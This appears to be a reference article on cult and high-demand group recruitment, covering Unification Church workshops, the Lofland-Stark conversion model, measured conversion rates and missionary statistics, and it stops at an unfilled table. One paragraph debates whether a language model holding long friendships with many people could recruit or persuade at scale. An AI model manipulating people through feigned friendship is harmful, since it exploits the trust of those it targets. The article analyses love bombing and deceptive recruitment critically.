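# Cults, Coercive Control and Recruitment Through Relationships

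## What high-demand groups are and how recruitment is counted

A high-demand group is one that asks for much of a member's time, money, obedience and social life. Many are religious, such as the Unification Church of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, whose followers the press called Moonies. Others are political or commercial. Such groups find most of their members through affective bonds, which are ties of friendship, love or kinship between a member and a possible recruit. Most of the people they approach never join.

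Groups differ in how much they demand of their members. Pitchford, Bader and Stark (2001), in *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements*, compare what several religions require. Hare Krishna devotees must seek converts, give up possessions and dress in a way that sets them apart. Latter-day Saints (Mormons) give up alcohol, pay a tithe and serve a two-year mission, but they live among outsiders, may marry them and may take any job. A typical New Age group requires hardly anything beyond a general openness to the supernatural. The groups that the sociologist Roy Wallis (1984), in *Three Types of New Religious Movement*, called world-rejecting are at the demanding end of this range. Membership in them is a full-time occupation. Members live in the community, normally work for it, and may have to break with family, friends and career.

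Pitchford and her co-authors also cite the argument that heavy demands drive away people who want a group's benefits without the work, so those who remain are unusually committed. An outsider who meets only the remaining members can easily attribute their commitment to persuasion when it results from this selection.

A high-demand group asks a great deal of its members, but it doesn't necessarily practise coercive control, a sustained pattern of isolation, monitoring, rules and threats by which one party dominates another's daily life. A husband can also practise coercive control without any group being involved. Three Australian states already treat it as a crime between intimate partners, The Daily Aus reported in *Victorian inquiry report leaks details of cult survivors*. In July 2026, a parliamentary committee in a fourth state, Victoria, recommended a law against the same conduct in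 groups. In her foreword to the committee's second volume, the Parliament of Victoria's *In their words* (2026), the chair, Ella George, grants that many groups hold strong beliefs or expect commitment, and says her concern is deliberate coercion and manipulation.

### The quarrel over the word "cult"

Some sociologists use "cult" as a neutral technical term that does not imply harm. Pitchford and her co-authors define a church as a religious organisation that supports the norms of the surrounding society, a sect as a deviant organisation with traditional beliefs, and a cult as a deviant organisation with novel ones. By these definitions, the Hare Krishna movement is a sect in India and a cult in France, and Catholicism is a cult when missionaries bring it to a non-Christian society.

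In ordinary speech, the word "cult" implies little beyond disapproval. In January 1979, two months after more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana, a survey asked residents of Washington, DC, for their opinions of a list of religious movements, including one that did not exist. The sociologist Eileen Barker (1986) reports in *Religious Movements* that one respondent in ten claimed to have heard of the imaginary cult and over a quarter thought badly of it.

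Prejudice is one reason to drop the word "cult", and Barker (2014), in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, adds a logical one. If "cult" means a group that abuses its members, nobody can investigate whether cults abuse their members, because they do by definition. Researchers have to identify the groups by some other feature and then check for abuse. Scholars therefore use the term "new religious movement" for a recently founded religion, whether or not it is high-demand. Barker counts a religion as new if most of its members belong to the first generation. These movements are useful for studying recruitment because nearly everyone in them is a convert. Barker notes that converts tend to be more enthusiastic than people born into a religion, and that new converts often leave as quickly as they joined.

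People who campaign against cults can fairly reply that they and sociologists have been asking different questions. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* coming away with that impression after meeting officers of the American Family Foundation, then the largest organisation of its kind in the United States, in the late 1990s. The sociologists wanted to know what new religions were like, while the foundation wanted to know what harm cults did and took no interest in groups that did none. For a recruit's parents, the question of harm is the urgent one, and the term "new religious movement" is not much help with it because it includes many harmless groups and excludes sales organisations and controlling partners.

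Attempts at compromise have not settled the argument over the word "cult". The sociologist James Richardson, who has traced its shift from technical term to insult, discusses efforts to save it by merging its scholarly and popular meanings, as well as proposals to keep it out of legal proceedings. The Victorian committee chose "coercive high-control group" because it reasoned that a law about "cults" would risk singling out groups for their identity or beliefs rather than their conduct. "High-demand group" implies less, since it describes what a group asks of its members and not whether it harms them.

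### Audiences, clients and members

Joining can mean very different things. The American sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge, who kept the word "cult" in its technical sense, sorted cults by how much they organise the people involved. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* summarises their scheme in *New Religious Movements*. An audience cult has almost no organisation, and its followers are consumers who read, listen or watch. In a client cult, those who provide a spiritual service are organised, but their customers are organised only loosely or not at all. A cult movement tries to meet all of a follower's spiritual needs, though such movements differ widely in how much time and energy they demand.

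The three types leave different kinds of evidence. *Client and Audience Cults in America* (Bainbridge and Stark, 1980) mapped the first two using sources that included *Fate*, a magazine about the paranormal, and the initiation records of Transcendental Meditation, which teaches a meditation technique. Subscribing to a magazine or paying for a course shows interest, but far less commitment than moving into a commune. Figures for the New Age in 1990 illustrate the difference. Pitchford and her co-authors point out that the *New Age Journal* sold fewer than 150,000 copies, and that a very large national survey suggested no more than 20,000 Americans regarded New Age as their main religious identity.

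Some groups don't fit a single type. Barker's 1986 review lists the Church of Scientology among several movements that fall between a body of full-time devotees and a business with a clientele. Most new religions, even at their most intense, have had a small committed core and a much larger number of looser affiliates. Comparing two groups' success at recruiting therefore requires knowing what the recruits agreed to do.

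### The recruitment funnel

Recruitment is the whole process from first contact to membership. Retention means that a member stays for a stated length of time. Conversion is harder to define. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* reports scholarly views ranging from a simple change of membership to a deep shift in identity, and one can happen without the other. While studying an early Unification Church group, Stark and his colleague John Lofland noticed two men who looked around and grinned at each other during prayers while everyone else kept their eyes shut. A head count would have included both men as members.

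A conversion *rate* is based only on head counts. It is the share of people at a stated starting stage who reach a stated later stage, and it can't be interpreted unless both stages are given. The recruitment funnel is the sequence of stages, with the share of people lost at each. Usually the group asks for somewhat more at each stage, and each step a person takes makes the next easier to accept. This is called commitment escalation.

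Members of a hypothetical group stop 10,000 strangers in the street over a year. They invite the friendlier ones to an evening meal, then invite interested guests to a residential workshop.

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | Share of first contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact in the street | 10,000 | – | 100% |
| Comes to a meal | 500 | 5% | 5% |
| Attends the workshop | 100 | 20% | 1% |
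| Joins | 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Still a member after two years | 4 | 40% | 0.04% |

A critic who wants to show that the group is ineffective at recruiting can say that it converts 0.1% of the people it approaches. A worried parent whose daughter has just left for the workshop will hear that 10% of those who attend join. Both figures are correct and are based on the same ten recruits. The 10% is close to what Barker found at real Unification Church workshops. The rate is 2% when measured from the meal. Counting only lasting members lowers the workshop's rate from 10% to 4%.

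The choice of stages also affects what a rate can show about persuasion. Suppose the members get better at spotting likely recruits and invite only 50 of the dinner guests to the workshop, and the same ten join. The workshop rate doubles to 20%, while the rate from first contact stays the same. The workshop rate rises because the group has become more selective, pursuing only some of the people it might have persuaded, even though its members are no more persuasive than before.

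The group has also saved work. If each street approach takes three minutes of a member's time, each dinner guest two hours and each workshop guest twenty, the original funnel takes 500 hours in the street, 1,000 at dinners and 2,000 at the workshop. That is 350 hours of recruiters' time for each person who joins and 875 for each who stays two years. The smaller workshop reduces the time per joiner to 250 hours. Most of the hours go into the late stages, where recruiters are building relationships, so a group with few members and long working days has good reason to be selective about who reaches those stages.

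Recruitment rates matter in debates about artificial intelligence. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation, could in principle keep up long friendships with a great many people at once. Some argue that this would add little to a machine's persuasive power, since practised human recruiters fail with nearly everyone, even when they have a guest's attention for days. The Conversation's *Why the label cult gets in the way of understanding new religions* supports the claim about human recruiters, reporting that the Unification Church's recruitment rates were very low, whatever one calls its methods. Others reply that human recruiters are few, tired and selective, so low rates may reflect a shortage of time or a decision not to pursue most people, rather than a persuasion ceiling, a limit on how far any persuader, however skilled, can move people.

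### Who gets counted

Both sides of that argument need good figures, but the figures often leave out how many people a group first contacted. Lofland and Stark relied on narrative field notes in their study of the Unification Church, and learned far too little about the people who spent time with the group but never joined. This made it hard to test their explanation of why others did join.

Former members can describe the later stages, but the ones who come forward are not typical. In the 1970s and 1980s some families hired "deprogrammers", who kidnapped members and held them until they renounced their faith. Several studies that Barker reviews found that people who had left voluntarily condemned their old movements considerably less than the deprogrammed did. Writers who believed in brainwashing relied heavily on the deprogrammed for evidence. Audiences also prefer some accounts to others.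 Barker attended a meeting of FAIR, a British organisation critical of cults, where a woman stood up and shouted, "We don't want to hear this," after four former members explained that the ideas and the enthusiasm had attracted them, and that later they had grown disillusioned or simply wanted to move on.

The Victorian inquiry shows the same difficulty. Its anonymous questionnaire drew 317 responses, and 94.9% of respondents reported psychological harm, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Lived experiences of cults and high-control groups*. The responses are strong evidence that such harm occurs and of the forms it takes, but they don't show how common it is among everyone who has belonged to a demanding group, because people with a bad experience had the most reason to answer. Bernard Doherty's *Anti-Cultism Down Under* (2026) goes much further, calling the inquiry's conclusions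 biased and unsubstantiated. But self-selection can also hide harm. Many witnesses feared the consequences and would speak only in confidence, and others may have been too frightened to speak at all.

In the questionnaire reported in the Parliament of Victoria's *Impact of high-control groups revealed* (2025), 38% of respondents said they had become involved through a friend or relative. Because this is a share of people who got involved, and nobody counted those who said no, it can't be used to work out how likely an invitation from a friend or relative is to succeed.

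Current members' accounts are slanted the other way, because they dwell on a movement's good points and keep quiet about the rest. To correct for this, Barker insisted on a complete list of the Unification Church's British members, picked her interviewees from it at random, and also talked to former members and opponents. Critics still called her a cult apologist. She had attended some conferences at the movement's expense, and later thought this might have been a mistake.

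The other main fault in the figures is that groups count joiners more carefully than leavers. Joining often has a date and a ceremony, while people may leave by no longer turning up, and Pitchford and her co-authors warn that religious groups are often unwilling to discuss those who have gone. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, the chairman of FAIR objected that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right. If members stay for two years on average, 75 recruits a year will keep a group at 150 members, while 750 people join over a decade. Barker put the church's full-time membership in the West at no more than 10,000 at any one time, with perhaps 30,000 or more passing through during the 1970s. A running total of joiners would make such a movement look three times its size. Births can mislead in a similar way, as the Amish have grown through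 large families, with hardly any recruitment from outside.

Even an accurate count of leavers is hard to interpret without knowing what members stood to lose by leaving. The Morrisites, a nineteenth-century offshoot of the Mormons, lost only a few dissenters although one prophecy after another failed. Many of them had recently emigrated from Europe and knew nobody outside the group. Anyone who left had to give up their property, and leavers were often threatened with death.

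## The Unification Church's workshops in the 1970s

Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in Seoul in 1954, and his first missionaries reached the West a few years later. According to *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018), Western membership had perhaps reached only a couple of hundred by the end of the 1960s, and the church became widely known in America and Europe only after Moon settled in the United States and made several national speaking tours in the early 1970s. His new followers were mostly young, white, middle-class and well educated. They gave up promising careers to sell flowers and recruit in the street, and they expected to marry a partner Moon chose, sometimes within hours of meeting. Their parents wanted to know how this could have happened. Recruitment took place mostly through a series of meals and residential workshops that could take a stranger to full-time membership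 in a few weeks.

### From the street to the communal house

In the summer of 1975, Chris Edwards had just graduated from Yale with top marks in philosophy, and his girlfriend had left him. In Berkeley, California, a man his age invited him to dinner with the "family" he lived with. Edwards described the experience in a memoir, *Crazy for God*, which The New York Review of Books retold at length in an article hostile to the church. His hosts smiled constantly, piled brownies on his plate and took a passionate interest in him. That night a yellow school bus took him to their farm at Boonville, ninety miles north of San Francisco. After three days of songs, games and talk about God, he signed up for another week, and then signed a pledge to stay for three. By the fourth week he was helping to win over newcomers. Barely six weeks after the dinner he was a full-time member, selling flowers in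 Berkeley and telling buyers that the money would help deprived children, although it went into Moon's bank accounts.

This is rapid commitment escalation. The people at the dinner asked Edwards to come for a weekend, not to join a religion. Later they asked him for a week, and then three weeks. Each time he was among people he already liked, and the new request was not much larger than the one he had just granted.

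Edwards is not a neutral witness, because he left after seven months when his parents had Ted Patrick kidnap him for deprogramming. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, the sociologists Greil and Rudy (1984) trust converts' memories of events more than their memories of motives and feelings, because someone whose outlook has changed will also see the past differently. The same rule suits former members, so Edwards's account of the bus, the pledge form and the six weeks is fairly reliable, and his explanation of why he stayed is less so.

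The last step was to move in for good. Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, report that the church's first American followers, whom they studied in the early 1960s, put most of their effort into getting sympathisers, even merely curious ones, to live in the group's shared houses. One woman, the sister of a German immigrant, stayed in her own apartment through 11 months of pressure. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to complete dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary. The workshops of the 1970s moved this step earlier, so that guests at Boonville lived with members from the first night, before agreeing with anything they taught.

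### Constant company, praise and the missing name

Workshop guests had very little time alone. Edwards could not go to the bathroom by himself, and when he phoned home a member listened in. An experienced member stayed with him day and night and reinterpreted his earlier life according to the church's beliefs. When Barker did research at Camp K, another Californian workshop, she found that guests recounted their dreams before breakfast and members explained what the dreams really meant. Such constant company gives guests friends quickly, but it also makes it hard for them to compare doubts with one another.

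In 1975 a Columbia University student who disliked the church's politics and disagreed with its doctrine took its week-long course at Barrytown, New York, as research. After two days he was wavering over beliefs he had held since he was thirteen. Each trainee had an assigned "buddy", always a long-standing member, and was not supposed to confide in anyone else. Smoking was also banned, so he slipped out of the dormitory at night for a cigarette. He met other men doing the same, and soon belonged to a group of five who shared their doubts in secret. Two days later they were openly refusing to cooperate with the buddy system. When he left at the end of the week, his hosts never called the taxi they had promised, and his backpack disappeared until he threatened to sue. This is one man's recollection, written years later, after he had become convinced that the church practised thought reform.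 If it is accurate, the course could shake a hostile and well-informed visitor within two days, but the effect depended on keeping doubters apart, because a few private conversations were enough to undo it.

Members learned to shower guests with flattery, smiles and attention, a technique known as love bombing. The affection also worked as a reward, since guests who joined in enthusiastically got more compliments, hugs and sweets. The flattery was sometimes clumsy. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book on the church, quotes Barker's recollection that someone in Liverpool told her she had a beautiful nose, and that in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". Sexton calls the affection bogus, and some of it probably was, but a member who had arrived as a guest only a month earlier, as Edwards had, may well have meant it.

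Recruits often didn't learn the church's name until late. Lofland and Stark report that in the early 1960s members found recruits mainly by going to other groups' religious gatherings and posing as fellow seekers. One member, whom they call Lester, met a young housewife this way at a retreat held by followers of the clairvoyant Edgar Cayce. He took her to the beach and told her that the Messiah was already on earth. Edwards spent weeks on the farm at Boonville without learning that it belonged to the Unification Church. Members justified such concealment with a doctrine of "heavenly deception", which held that outsiders belonged to Satan's world and that nobody had to respect its standards of honesty. Church members told the psychiatrist Marc Galanter that deception had brought in about half of the American recruits in the peak years of the early 1970s.

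Moon's reputation gave recruiters a strong reason to hide their link to him. Near the end of the decade, a survey asked roughly a thousand Americans born between 1940 and 1952 how they felt about 155 named people. As Barker recounts, only 1% said they admired Moon, and the share who did not admire him was second only to that for the murderer Charles Manson. An honest invitation would presumably have put off many people in the street. By hiding the link, recruiters delayed that reaction until the guest had friends in the group. But concealment can't account for every recruit. Sexton, citing Barker's book, reports that 18% of American members had not realised whose church it was until after they joined. The other 82% apparently knew by the time they joined, but they may not have known when they accepted the first dinner or got on the bus.

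### Seven conditions for conversion

Lofland and Stark's article is the best-known attempt to explain why a few people fully converted. The two sociologists changed names to protect their subjects, so Moon appears as "Mr. Chang" and his missionary to America as "Miss Lee". They observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963, and less closely for another year. They also interviewed converts, their families and some people who had taken an interest but not joined. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts and had full information on every part of their model for 15 of them.

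The model has seven conditions. Each one reduces the number of people still available to the group, which is why Lofland and Stark compared the whole to a funnel. They argued that a convert needs all seven, and that together the seven are enough:

1. The person has felt acute strain for a long time, usually because of some frustrated hope.
2. The person looks for the answer in religion, not in psychiatry or politics.
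3. Ordinary churches have not helped, and the person has become a religious seeker who tries one teaching after another.
4. The person meets the group at a turning point, such as a move to a new town, a failed business or the end of a course of study.
5. The person has, or forms, an affective bond with at least one member.
6. The person has no close ties outside the group, or those ties do not get in the way.
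7. The person spends time with committed members every day, or even every hour.

The first six conditions produce what Lofland and Stark call a verbal convert, who sincerely professes the belief but does little for the group. Daily contact with members turns a verbal convert into a total convert, who gives the group time, money and labour.

Lofland and Stark's most influential finding was that friendship usually came before belief. "Final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends," they wrote. Miss Lee first won over a woman they call Bertha, a newcomer to a small settlement in the Pacific Northwest. Bertha's friends Minnie Mae and Alice followed, then Alice's husband Merwin, then Merwin's workmate Elmer. Lester, the most intellectual of the converts, still had objections to the doctrine weeks after he had turned his life over to Miss Lee.

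Ties outside the group could also draw people away from it. A newly married university student was growing close to Lester and Miss Lee, but his wife tried to accept the teaching and could not. One night he rushed in just before a prayer meeting and announced in tears that he was finished with the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and did not stop believing it completely until months later.

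The model rests on thin evidence about people who never joined. It also relies on converts' descriptions of their earlier lives, given after they had converted, and a new believer has reason to remember the past as miserable and the first meeting as a turning point. Lofland and Stark conceded that their converts' troubles did not seem different in kind from those of many other people. They also warned that a model built on one tiny group might not fit others.

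Later researchers applied the Lofland-Stark model to other groups. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips compared it with their own findings on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement in America, and concluded that only intensive interaction with members seemed essential there. Greil and Rudy then reviewed ten case studies, the original and nine others on groups as different as Hare Krishna, the Mormons and a UFO cult.

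Affective bonds with members were important in eight of the ten cases. The exceptions were the UFO cult, whose beliefs and organisation discouraged close friendships, and the Mormons, where the researchers had recorded a change of church but no sign of a change in outlook. In their text, Greil and Rudy report intensive interaction in all ten cases, which slightly overstates the evidence. Members of the UFO cult had limited contact with one another, though the group demanded great commitment, and Greil and Rudy's table records no evidence of intensive interaction for the Mormons.

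The other conditions had less support. Six of the ten groups had recruited religious seekers, and in six the recruits' outside ties were weak or no longer mattered. Both conditions appeared mainly in groups that the public looked down on and that expected members to give up their former lives. Respectable groups could recruit through members' relatives and colleagues, so they needed seekers less and had little reason to separate anyone from friends. Greil and Rudy had little confidence in the reports of strain and turning points, because few studies had checked whether people who did not convert would report the same things. One study that did, on Catholic Pentecostals, found that a matched group of non-members reported about as much strain.

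The Unification Church was unpopular and very demanding, so Lofland and Stark's model still describes it better than it describes most groups. But a condition that every convert meets may be just as common among people who go home. If all the guests at a weekend workshop make friends there, friendship can't explain why only a few of them stay. Researchers had to test the guests who left to find out how they differed from those who stayed.

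### Who stayed and who went home

For *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), Galanter gave participants in the Unification Church's workshops a battery of psychological tests at several points during a structured 21-day sequence. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and 9% of the original participants eventually joined the church. Barker gives the number of participants as 104, so about 74 left after the first weekend, 30 continued and nine joined.

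The people who continued after the first weekend felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. Those who dropped out later believed as much as the people who joined and felt just as attached to the group, but they had stronger personal ties outside it, as Lofland and Stark's account of the newly married student would suggest. Among people who stayed past the first weekend, joining therefore depended more on these outside ties than on belief or attachment to the group.

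The comparison is small, with about nine joiners and some 21 late dropouts. A moderate difference in belief could easily go unnoticed in groups of that size, so the finding that the two groups believed equally is less certain than the finding about outside ties. This study was also the only one Greil and Rudy knew of that had measured strain during conversion. They report that workshop participants scored lower on a well-being scale than a matched group of non-members. The workshops therefore seem to have attracted people who were less happy than average, although this comparison doesn't show that unhappiness determined which of them joined.

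Barker's British study was much larger. It began when a member named Matthew, a Cambridge history graduate, complained to her that a sociologist was about to speak on the church using only press reports and one disaffected former member. She replied that the church let no scholars in, and he asked whether she would study it if it did. Agreeing on terms took about two years. Barker's *Living Divine Principle* draws on her participant observation in the English communities in 1976 and 1977, when she was trying to work out why people stayed. She lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and conducted interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more. Her questionnaires covered 224 British members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend one. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* dates them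 to 1978–79. She also questioned control groups with no connection to the church to compare joiners with other young people.

Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join the church. Most of those who joined left voluntarily within two years, and under 4% of the original guests were still members in 1981.

Summaries of Barker's book, *The making of a Moonie* (1984), disagree about how many workshop guests joined for more than a week. Sexton writes that 10% did, while a later summary says 8%. Probably 10% joined and about a fifth of them left within days, so 8% would be correct for those who stayed more than a week. The difference is only 20 people in a group of 1,000. A more important discrepancy concerns the 90% who did not join. Some accounts say they broke off all contact after the workshop, but Barker says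 only that they did not become Unificationists. In Galanter's study, a fifth of all participants went on to a longer workshop and still did not join.

| | Galanter (United States) | Barker (London area, 1979) |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a first workshop | 104 people | over 1,000 people |
| Went on to a longer workshop | 29% | – |
| Joined | 9% | about 10% |
| Stayed more than a week after joining | – | 8% or 10% |
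| Still a member two years later | – | under 4% |

A psychiatrist and a sociologist working separately in two countries found almost the same rate, so it is reasonable to conclude that about one workshop guest in ten joined. Neither measured how many of the people approached on the street went on to join. The 1,621 applications can't be used to work this out, because every applicant had already said yes to a recruiter.

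### Boonville's reputation

Many people thought Boonville did far better than this. Lofland looked at the church again in 1978 and was struck by the change. In its early days it had seemed to gain converts almost by accident, but from about 1972, he wrote, it had built what might prove to be one of the most effective conversion organisations ever devised. The San Francisco area, where Boonville's guests came from, became the church's largest source of American recruits. Some British members regarded their American counterparts as fanatics.

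The camp was probably unusually persuasive. Recruiters took guests straight from dinner to a remote farm, which left them no time to reconsider or talk to a friend. The guests did not know who ran the farm. Members followed a set method, and within weeks new converts were trying to persuade newcomers.

The evidence for a higher conversion rate is much weaker. An area can produce the most recruits just because its members invite the most people, and the Bay Area had plenty of young travellers and students to invite. Much of the camp's reputation came from former members and their parents. In one survey of 426 former members of 48 groups, 44% came from the Unification Church, and 70% of all respondents had been deprogrammed. The psychologist Michael Langone, who worked with former members and their families, later surveyed 301 people from 101 groups. Only 5% came from the Unification Church,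 and 13% of all respondents had been deprogrammed. In Langone's view, families in the late 1970s took Boonville as the model of how all cults recruited because so many of their children had passed through it.

None of these sources gives the number of guests who spent a weekend at the farm and went home. Edwards's memoir describes one conversion in detail, which can't establish a rate for all the guests. Boonville may well have converted a larger share of its guests than the London workshops did, but these surveys and memoirs do not show how much larger.

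### Langone's reply

Barker concluded from her figures that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Langone did not dispute the figures but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought it a remarkable success that almost 4% of guests were full-time members two years after a short workshop. He compared this with the mass meetings of the evangelist Billy Graham, where only about 1% of those attending answered the call to come forward. Those who did then went home to their families and jobs, while the Unification Church's recruits became full-time missionaries.

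He was right to take the size of the commitment into account. Few weekend courses persuade one guest in 25 to give up a career. But the two percentages are shares of different groups. Graham's 1% is a share of everyone who attended a public meeting, whereas the workshop guests had already accepted an invitation to spend days living with members.

The exposure was also not very brief, since anyone who was still a member in 1981 had usually gone from the first workshop to longer ones and then lived among believers for two years. The 4% therefore reflects how well the church kept people as well as how well it recruited them. The share who joined at all, about 10%, is a better measure of what the workshops achieved, and it supports Langone's case more strongly than the figure he chose. More than six in ten of those recruits had left by the end of the second year, most of them without help from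 a deprogrammer.

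## Latter-day Saint and Jehovah's Witness missionaries

Galanter and Barker started counting at the workshop, so neither could say how many strangers a recruiter had to approach to gain one member. Two larger religions have kept better records of the earlier stages. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints sends young men and women, and some retired couples, on full-time missions at their own or their families' expense. Jehovah's Witnesses belong to a Christian movement that has preached since the nineteenth century that the end of the world is near. The movement expects every member in good standing to spend several hours a week spreading its message, often from door to door. Neither religion makes converts move into a commune. Their records help to show how much work it takes to gain a convert and how much difference a friend inside the group makes.

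### Strangers' doors and friends' homes

The best-known figures come from Stark and Bainbridge's *Networks of Faith* (1980). Stark, in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, recalls that a fellow sociologist and Latter-day Saint, Armand Mauss, gave him the results of a large number of missionary contacts. They covered all the missionaries in Washington state in 1976 and 1977. Everton (2013), in *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?*, reproduces the rates:

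| How the missionaries met the person | Contacts that led to a conversion |
|---|---|
| Door-to-door call, no member involved | 0.1% |
| Referral from a member, whom the missionaries did not name | 7% |
| Referral from a member, whom they named | 8% |
| Appointment set up by a member | 34% |
| Meeting in the home of a Latter-day Saint friend or relative | 50% |

The first and last rates start from different stages of recruitment, so they don't show that friendship makes a missionary 500 times as persuasive. Someone who answers the door has shown no interest in religion, while someone who goes to a friend's house to meet missionaries has usually agreed to listen. Stark (1998), in *The Basis of Mormon Success*, says that missionaries often come in only after friends or relatives have brought a person to a serious level of interest. Members also choose which friends to invite.

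The two kinds of referral help separate these effects. When missionaries didn't name the member who sent them, their visit looked much like any other call from a stranger, yet 7% of these contacts led to a conversion. Naming the member added only one percentage point. Most of the seventyfold improvement over ordinary doors therefore probably came from whom the members chose to refer and anything they had already told those people about the church. The much higher rates for appointments and home meetings combine further selection with the friend's persuasion, and the table can't show how much each contributed.

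Everton, following Stark and Bainbridge, describes an article in the church's official magazine that instructed members to form close friendships with outsiders, to play down or avoid religion while doing so, and to mention only later that they were Mormons. Boonville's recruiters also befriended people before identifying the group, but their recruits were ninety miles from home when they learned the truth, unlike a neighbour who learns it over dinner.

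### Where members first met the group

Many members of other movements also join through people they know. Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980), in *Social Networks and Social Movements*, collected figures from earlier studies. Everton's version of their table includes nine of these studies, and in eight of them most members had joined through relatives, friends or acquaintances. The share was 59% among Catholic Pentecostals, 74% among evangelicals, 90% among volunteers for the March of Dimes charity, and between 92% and 100% in three studies of the Japanese Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai.

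Hare Krishna was the exception. Of 63 devotees, only 3% had joined through someone they knew. Everton's explanation is that devotees had to cut their ties outside the movement, so they had no outside friends to recruit and had to look for strangers in public places.

Like the Victorian questionnaire, these studies counted only people who joined. If a group's members never spoke to strangers, 100% of its recruits would be members' friends, even if nearly all the friends they asked said no.

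Everton calls recruitment through social ties about as close to a law as social science gets. Lewis (2014) disagrees in *Social Networks and Conversion*, where his data on various new religions show that existing networks are not always the main point of first contact, and that the main route can change as a movement develops. He thinks researchers missed this because they assumed that members of different new religions were similar, and usually studied each group at a single point in its history. König (1999), in *Patterns of Movement Recruitment*, argues that the New Age movement recruits people who lack close, emotionally satisfying networks. The evidence from China is disputed. In *Networks and Religion*, Everton cites one study reporting that illegal house churches recruit many people from outside members' networks, and another in which 90% of rural Christians first encountered the faith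 through an acquaintance, relative or neighbour.

Some early Latter-day Saints joined through people they already knew, while others had no tie to a member. *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion* (2022), a post on the Latter-day Saint blog Times and Seasons, mapped who had known whom before joining and found that the first members were mostly a few family clusters. But of 166 members in Kirtland, Ohio, whose first contact could be traced, 47% had heard of the church through missionaries or printed material, although some of them may also have known a member. One early convert, Parley Pratt, had no previous tie to any member. The church reached the preacher Sidney Rigdon through Pratt, and Rigdon then brought in more than a hundred of his own congregation.

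Lewis's evidence is a good reason to doubt that recruits usually need a friend in the group before first contact. It is a much weaker objection to Lofland and Stark's claim that a convert either already has a bond with a member or forms one during conversion. Edwards, for example, made his friends in the group only after he had come to dinner.

### A year of lessons in southern Brazil

Stark and Bainbridge's rates compare different kinds of people, whereas Poulsen (2026), in *What Missionary Activities Lead to Baptisms?*, compared the same missionaries in different weeks. He had served in the Latter-day Saint mission at Santa Maria in southern Brazil, which sent all its missionaries a monthly report with every pair's weekly figures. His data cover 233 missionaries in about 90 areas during 2011.

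In an average week, a pair of missionaries taught 15 lessons by themselves and five with a local church member present. They also found eight new people who agreed to a second visit, and baptised 0.22 people, or about one every four and a half weeks. Roughly one in 37 of those who agreed to a second visit was baptised. Poulsen estimates that 100 additional contacts with strangers produced 3.5 people who agreed to a second visit. Multiplying the two rates gives about one baptism per 1,000 contacts, the same as in Washington. The match is partly luck, because some of the people who agreed to a second visit were not found by contacting strangers.

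Poulsen tested two ideas that missionaries have about what makes them successful. One is that they need to find the "golden investigator", a person who is ready to accept the message. If so, meeting more people should lead to more baptisms. The other is that success depends on the process, above all on bringing people into contact with the local congregation. In that case, lessons with a member present should matter most.

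He used a regression to estimate how weekly baptisms changed with the number of contacts, new people and lessons of each kind in that week and the five weeks before. The model controlled for the area, the week of the year and the individual missionaries, so in effect it estimates how many more baptisms to expect when the same missionaries in the same place teach one more lesson.

Each extra lesson with a member present was associated with 0.0158 more baptisms the following week, compared with 0.00856 for a lesson without one. That is one more baptism for every 63 accompanied lessons, or for every 117 unaccompanied ones. The difference in church attendance was larger, with 0.111 more people attending that week for each extra accompanied lesson and 0.043 more for each unaccompanied one.

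Contacting more strangers or finding more people to teach did not increase baptisms, even 11 weeks later. Referrals from members didn't increase them either, although attendance rose briefly. The finding about referrals is hard to reconcile with the figures from Washington. Each pair of missionaries followed up about one referral a week, and if 7% of those had led to a baptism, referrals would have accounted for a third of the total. Poulsen concludes that new friendships in the congregation mattered more in this mission than people's existing ties.

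Bringing a member nearly doubles the baptisms per lesson but saves only about a fifth of the total labour when the member's time is counted. For each extra baptism, two missionaries teaching alone put in 234 person-lessons (117 lessons with two people at each), while two missionaries and a member put in 190. Missionaries may still prefer to bring a member, since their only extra work is arranging the visit.

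Poulsen cautions that missionaries may make more effort to bring a member when a student already seems likely to accept baptism. The association would then partly reflect how missionaries choose which students meet a member. He couldn't test this because he had only weekly totals for each pair of missionaries, not a record of each student's progress. The causal interpretation would be stronger if members' availability varied mostly by chance.

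The finding about contacts is also limited to additional contacts in a mission where pairs were already meeting eight new people a week; missionaries who met nobody would have nobody to teach. Pairs with few students may also spend more time looking for new ones, which would make contacts appear less useful than they are. Poulsen tried to allow for this by including contacts from earlier weeks. David Stewart, another researcher of Latter-day Saint missions, puts much more emphasis on finding people. On Cumorah, a website about missionary work, he recalls that the average missionary in his Russian mission approached only five to ten new people a day. More contacts could help in a mission like that even if they make no difference in Santa Maria.

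Some missionaries were much more successful than others. The model explained 26% of the variation in baptisms. Of the explained variation, 39% was due to which missionaries were working in an area, 18% to the area itself and 16% to all recorded activities combined. The missionaries' share is probably too high, because the model has many more terms for missionaries than for areas and each term picks up some random variation. Even so, a count of lessons and contacts seems to miss much of what made a missionary effective.

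### Hours per baptism

Jehovah's Witnesses long published the hours their members spent preaching. *Why the Jehovah's Witnesses Grow so Rapidly* (Stark and Iannaccone, 1997) cites the movement's yearbook for 1,096,065,354 hours in 1994 and 1,514,287 baptisms over five years, or about 303,000 a year. Later totals come from Jehovah's Witnesses' *2019 Grand Totals* and *2023 Grand Totals*.

| Year | Hours of preaching | Baptisms | Hours per baptism |
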